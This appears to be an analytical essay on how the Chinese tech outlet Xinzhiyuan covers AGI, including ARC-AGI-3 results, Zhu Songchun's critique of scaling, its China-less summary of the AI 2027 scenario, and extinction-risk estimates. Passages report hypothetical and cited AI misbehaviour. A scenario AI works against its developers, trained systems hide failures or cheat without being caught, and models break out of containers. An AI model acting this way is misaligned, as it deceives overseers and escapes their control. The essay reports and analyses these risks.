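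Xinzhiyuan then reported Chollet's objection that AVO had solved only the public demonstration set, which consists of 25 games that anyone can study while building a system. ARC Prize keeps other games hidden because the test is meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. A system could therefore score perfectly on the public games and much lower on the hidden ones. Nvidia accepts that its result doesn't cover the hidden games, and has reworded its post to make the distinction clearer. The headline still gives the score as 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the public set, so Xinzhiyuan was more careful than its source on this point, although it put the explanation under a heading about AGI having been achieved.

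AVO's model stayed the same size and only the software around it changed, so its result is not evidence for scaling in the narrow sense. The result does count against the idea that a language model can't work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves and plan within it. AVO received every screen as a 64-by-64 grid of text characters, with no images. Its developers chose not to add an explicit world model, although a third system, Tycho, uses one. LeCun can fairly reply that a tidy grid of 4,096 cells isn't the physical world, and ARC doesn't test whether the same model could clear a table.

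### Zhu Songchun's alternative

Scaling also has prominent skeptics in China, and *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines their arguments. One is Zhu Songchun (朱松纯), who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He says people call today's models intelligent in the same loose way that they call a phone "smart", according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, which reproduces a feature from the journal *Science*.

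Zhu helped create the approach he now criticizes. In 2005 he built what BIGAI describes as the world's first large annotated image dataset, and he was an early advocate of using statistical methods to learn from data. He came to think that large datasets and particular machine-learning models would never be enough. He cites the Chinese philosophical school of Wang Yangming, which holds that the reality people see comes from the mind's perception, and wants AI to imitate the way the brain works from the top down. LeCun shares his low opinion of language models but hopes to have AI learn a world model from video.

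In January 2025 Zhu also told Economic View, an online outlet of the state-run China News Service, that China should try several routes to general AI instead of copying the American concentration on data and computing power. He suggested modelling human cognition, improving algorithms and learning from "small data". The headline of the interview, by Yuan (2025) in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, describes the race as a struggle over who controls the narrative (叙事权). Zhu seems to be worried partly about AGI coverage that consists mostly of American executives' statements. No signed Xinzhiyuan article on his argument turns up on the open web either.

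The feature that BIGAI reproduces treats DeepSeek's success as good news for Zhu, but it helps him only in part. DeepSeek's model is also a large language model, reportedly trained for less than six million dollars. Its low cost suggests that China can build such models with less computing power, but doesn't show whether Zhu's alternative would work better.

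## How does it present warnings of extinction and the case for acceleration to Chinese readers?

Zhu's worry about who controls the AGI narrative applies especially well to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China's best-known act is to steal the leading American model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it on 3 April 2025 with Alexander, Larsen and two other co-authors. They describe it as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, based on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI.

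Xinzhiyuan published an article on the report in less than a day, under the headline *末日时间表来了!前OpenAI研究员76页硬核推演:2027年ASI接管世界,人类成NPC* ("The doomsday timetable is here! Former OpenAI researcher's hardcore 76-page projection: ASI takes over the world in 2027, humans become NPCs"). NPCs are the background characters in a video game. The report has 71 pages, not the 76 in the headline.

### *AI 2027* without China

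Researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for reactions, mainly from 4 to 7 April, and found nine items: Xinzhiyuan's article, a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, two videos and five blog posts. Only Xinzhiyuan's article appeared in the mainstream media, where Sina Finance and The Paper carried it.

The article opens with a timeline that runs from "the world's most expensive AI" in late 2025 to December 2027, when a system called Agent-5 is consolidating its power and people have only a few months left to control their future. This contradicts the headline, which puts the takeover in 2027. Nothing in the timeline concerns China.

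The original has fifteen dated chapters before the story splits into two endings, and Xinzhiyuan's timeline draws on seven of them. The eight it leaves out include "China Wakes Up" (mid-2026), "China Steals Agent-2" (February 2027) and the chapters on national security, geopolitics and government oversight. The other three have little to do with China. They cover the clumsy agents of 2025, the training of Agent-2 and the attempt to align Agent-3 with its makers' intentions.

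Without China the plot loses much of its logic, because the rivalry is a main reason why the leading company doesn't slow down:

1. China is short of advanced chips and puts its new ones into a single huge data centre zone. The zone ends up with about 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI, roughly as much as one top American laboratory.
2. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 from OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. This keeps DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, close behind.
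3. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, then finds signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is working against it.
4. The people in charge can stop and investigate, but they fear that DeepCent will overtake them if they do. In one ending they carry on, and AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down, align their AI just in time and negotiate a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

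In the scenario, each side might prefer to slow down, but neither trusts the other to do the same. A reader who knows nothing of DeepCent will probably conclude instead that OpenBrain is reckless or that nobody can stop the technology. Possible remedies for the distrust, such as an agreement between the two governments, make no sense in a story with only one country.

The article ends by reporting that some experts find the scenario neither scientific nor realistic, and it quotes Ali Farhadi, who heads the Allen Institute for AI, and Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. The editors describe some of the team's views as quite extreme and mention that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 percent. The headline doesn't hint that the doomsday timetable is disputed.

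### Why the editors may have left it out

The researchers who compared the nine items say the material may be missing because the writer was cautious, an editor or the authorities ordered it left out, or the publisher's general rules excluded it. They also warn against reading too much into one article.

An order about this report seems unlikely. Xinzhiyuan published within a day, which left officials little time to react, and the *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China without special software. The Zhihu discussion, which had more than 155,000 views, included open arguments about China's role. A post on the developer site Juejin, whose title called the report science fiction, covered the theft of the model and even Taiwan, but only 24 people had seen it two weeks later.

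Three chapters that aren't about China are also missing, so shortening is part of the reason. But it doesn't explain why an article long enough for graphs, photographs and a section on critics left out China's half of the race. Self-censorship fits the omission best. An outlet that also appears on Sina Finance and The Paper has much more to lose than a blogger with 24 readers. A standing rule at the outlet would have the same effect as one writer's caution.

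The editors may also have had a commercial motive for cutting the spies, since they depend on readers forwarding their articles and might have wanted to avoid annoying them. Many of the Zhihu commenters objected to the scenario's portrayal of China as the antagonist, and one asked why former OpenAI people hated China when 28 percent of the company were Chinese immigrants.

Other writers also left China out, but not all of these omissions are separate evidence of censorship. Several writers repeated the wrong figure of 76 pages, which suggests they copied from one another. A blogger at Yumiok, for example, published a summary two days after Xinzhiyuan did, with the same page count and no mention of China. If the blogger worked from Xinzhiyuan's version, there would have been no mention of China to censor.

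### The second article

Xinzhiyuan returned to the scenario on 22 July 2025 with a long explanation of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than the ones its makers intended. Misalignment is why the scenario can end in extinction. Training rewards a system for behaviour that looks good to the people or programs that check it. An honest system will often score well, but so will one that has learned to hide its failures, and the developers can't easily tell them apart. This explanation is better than a timeline that only predicts extinction, because readers can follow the reasoning and look for weaknesses in it. The editors also promise "another ending", which the April headline didn't mention. Their explanation of misalignment still doesn't discuss China.

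The July article dates the report to 2021, probably because Kokotajlo wrote an earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", that year. OpenAI hired him a year later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his co-author Scott Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, and thinks the 2021 forecast could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the following four years.

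The wrong date makes the scenario look more impressive than it is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors described the AI agents of 2025 when early versions were already on sale. If he had described them in 2021, readers would have good reason to trust his predictions for 2027. His older forecast counts in his favour, but it is a different text and contains errors of its own.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now proposes slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers don't think anyone can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they want the world to be ready for it. Xinzhiyuan's article on Altman's four months came out seven weeks later and doesn't mention the proposal.

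### Ten percent of what?

On 10 September 2026, eleven days after telling readers that Altman had four months to deliver AGI, Xinzhiyuan published *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认：十年内AI灭绝人类概率超10%* ("Over 100 million views! Anthropic's head of alignment personally admits: more than 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years"). The headline puts the view count before the speaker and the danger. The verb 认 ("admit") makes the estimate sound like a confession, although people who work on AI safety have published such numbers for years.

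The financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried the article and links to it from its own report on the same week of warnings, Dong Jing's (董静) *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). The report says that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone 在十年末, literally "at the end of ten years". The original English was probably "by the end of the decade", meaning around 2030, but a Chinese reader could easily take the Chinese phrase to mean 2036.

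Geoffrey Hinton (辛顿), a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, has given the best-known estimates. Dong reports that the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everybody within ten years was above 10 percent. He answered that 10 percent wasn't "unreasonable", but that the risk was extremely hard to estimate because people had never made anything that might be smarter than themselves. The summary at the top of the report changes this to a belief that the chance is *more* than 10 percent. Here a sober financial site exaggerates a claim, as Xinzhiyuan does in its headlines.

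The period matters as much as the percentage:

| Speaker | Chance of extinction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10 to 20% | Three decades |
| Hinton to the BBC, September 2026 | 10% is not "unreasonable" | Ten years |
| Hinton to the *Guardian*, autumn 2026 | 10 to 20% | The next few decades |
| Anthropic's head of alignment, in Xinzhiyuan's headline | More than 10% | Ten years |

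A "10 percent" risk clearly means little unless the estimate gives the period it covers. If the risk were the same every year, 10 to 20 percent over thirty years would come to roughly 3.5 to 7 percent over the first ten, while 10 percent in each decade would come to 27 percent over thirty years. The risk surely isn't constant, since it depends on how capable the systems become.

Hinton himself doesn't treat the figure as a measurement. The Chinese outlet Zimubang (字母榜) describes his quarrel with Jensen Huang in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Huang had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist said it. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would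 get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

Huang is right that no experiment produced the number, but that doesn't make the risk small, and he offers no better estimate. His company would also sell fewer chips if AI development slowed down.

### Reasons and remedies

Dong's report includes the reasons that an extinction headline leaves out. Hinton fears devastating cyberattacks and viruses designed by AI. He thinks a sufficiently capable system would have countless ways to kill people, so developers have to work out how to build one that doesn't want to. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, argues that today's systems already have the hacking skills and persuasiveness to do serious harm, and that recent incidents show them planning over days or weeks. He suspects that companies' attempts to fix misalignment may only conceal it, because they end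 up rewarding systems that cheat without getting caught.

Dong also includes a dissenter, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere. Gomez calls the models the most powerful cyberweapons ever made, but he blames that summer's break-ins on weak container security, the software barriers that are supposed to keep a program isolated. He doesn't think the models have an inner drive towards autonomy. If he is right, better isolation would solve much of the problem, but if Bengio is right, it would only delay the problem, since a model that can plan for weeks will keep looking for a way through.

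虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) ("Hinton's latest interview"), an article on the business site Huxiu, gives the most space to remedies. Hinton wants governments to treat the most capable AI systems like new drugs, which an American company can't sell until it has persuaded the Food and Drug Administration that they are safe. Companies now release a model first and deal with the accidents afterwards. He thinks there may be only a year or two left to set up such a system, but he doesn't want AI development to stop, because it is too useful in science, medicine and education. The headline on the page itself gives only the warning that humanity may have just one or two years left to prepare.

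Chinese audiences can hear such warnings directly, as they did when Hinton spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He compared AI to a tiger cub, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. Someone who keeps a tiger must either train it not to attack or get rid of it, he said, and nobody can get rid of AI. He has also suggested spending at least a third of computing resources on keeping AI aligned with human intentions. The Chinese government backs the conference, so it evidently doesn't consider talk of an AI takeover taboo. This helps explain why Xinzhiyuan's editors kept the end of humanity in their April article but cut the rivalry between China and the United States.

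### The case for going faster

Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism (有效加速主义, or e/acc), emerged on American social media in 2022. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, similarly argued in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

The argument has some merit. About 60 million people die every year, and if AI could cure even a few of the main diseases, many people would die because of a year's delay. But a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction would end them permanently. Hinton makes this point when he says humanity gets no second chance if AI takes over. Accelerationists therefore have to show that the risk is tiny or that going slower wouldn't reduce it. The second claim is more promising, because a country that slows down alone may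 hand the lead to someone less careful. American accelerationists usually have China in mind, so this argument is hard to retell to Chinese readers without changes.

LeCun dismisses the fear of extinction for two reasons. He thinks that language models are too limited to pose this danger, and that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone. The recent ARC scores weaken the first reason but have no bearing on the second. Hinton and Bengio would reply that a system doesn't need to want power for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal.

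The split became famous in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Chinese media widely called the affair a 宫斗, a palace intrigue like those in historical television dramas, and many writers in both languages explained it as a fight between accelerationists and the safety camp. The two camps did exist, but the law firm that later reviewed the affair for OpenAI found that the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of worries about safety or the pace of development.

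Signed Xinzhiyuan articles on e/acc, the 2023 crisis or LeCun's dismissal don't turn up on the open web, so the outlet's position has to be judged from its other coverage, which doesn't consistently take a side. Its editors called the *AI 2027* team extreme in April 2025 and explained the team's main worry sympathetically in July. In August 2026 they wrote about AI building AI as a reason to believe Altman, and in September they put the extinction of humanity in a headline. They don't argue, as an accelerationist would, that the speed is worth the risk. In all these articles they favor the largest claim available, whichever camp it comes from.

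By mid-September the camps had become harder to tell apart. Dong reports that Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk were all calling for slower development and official review, while President Trump strongly opposed the calls for regulation. Readers who had seen Altman described two weeks earlier as a man in his "last battle" would have needed an explanation of the change.

### Do Chinese readers believe in AGI?

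Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, sees a "faith gap" over AGI in China. If she is right, Xinzhiyuan's readers may enjoy its stories of doom and triumph much as they would science fiction, without expecting either outcome. Some reactions to *AI 2027* fit this. Two people on Zhihu dismissed it as half science fiction, and a blogger on Tencent News called it scaremongering, though worth reading. The two Bilibili videos had 844 and 105 views.

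But low view counts are weak evidence that readers disbelieved the forecast, because small accounts get few views whatever they publish. The Zhihu discussion attracted far more people, some of whom had clearly read the English original. They argued about how hard alignment is and whether companies should keep their models closed. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had been right before.

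Prominent Chinese scientists take the danger seriously. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter that month. They include Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Yaqin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*.

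Both men had been working on this for two years, since starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in October 2023. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, produced a declaration that covers the possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. A Chinese editor could easily have found a local angle on extinction, but no signed Xinzhiyuan article on the October statement turns up on the open web.

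The official press has covered the subject too. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", carried a conversation about the proposed ban between a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This is good evidence that Chinese elites discuss superintelligence as a real possibility, but much weaker evidence about Xinzhiyuan's readers.

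Chinese policy presents AI differently from American warnings. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang called for AI that is accessible to everyone and for joint innovation and governance. DigiChina describes the 2026 conference, which Xi Jinping headlined, as a crucial chance for Beijing to offer an alternative model of global AI development while American laboratories kept stressing the risks of China's rise in AI. A Chinese editor who translates those laboratories' warnings in full will therefore sometimes be telling readers that China is one of the dangers.
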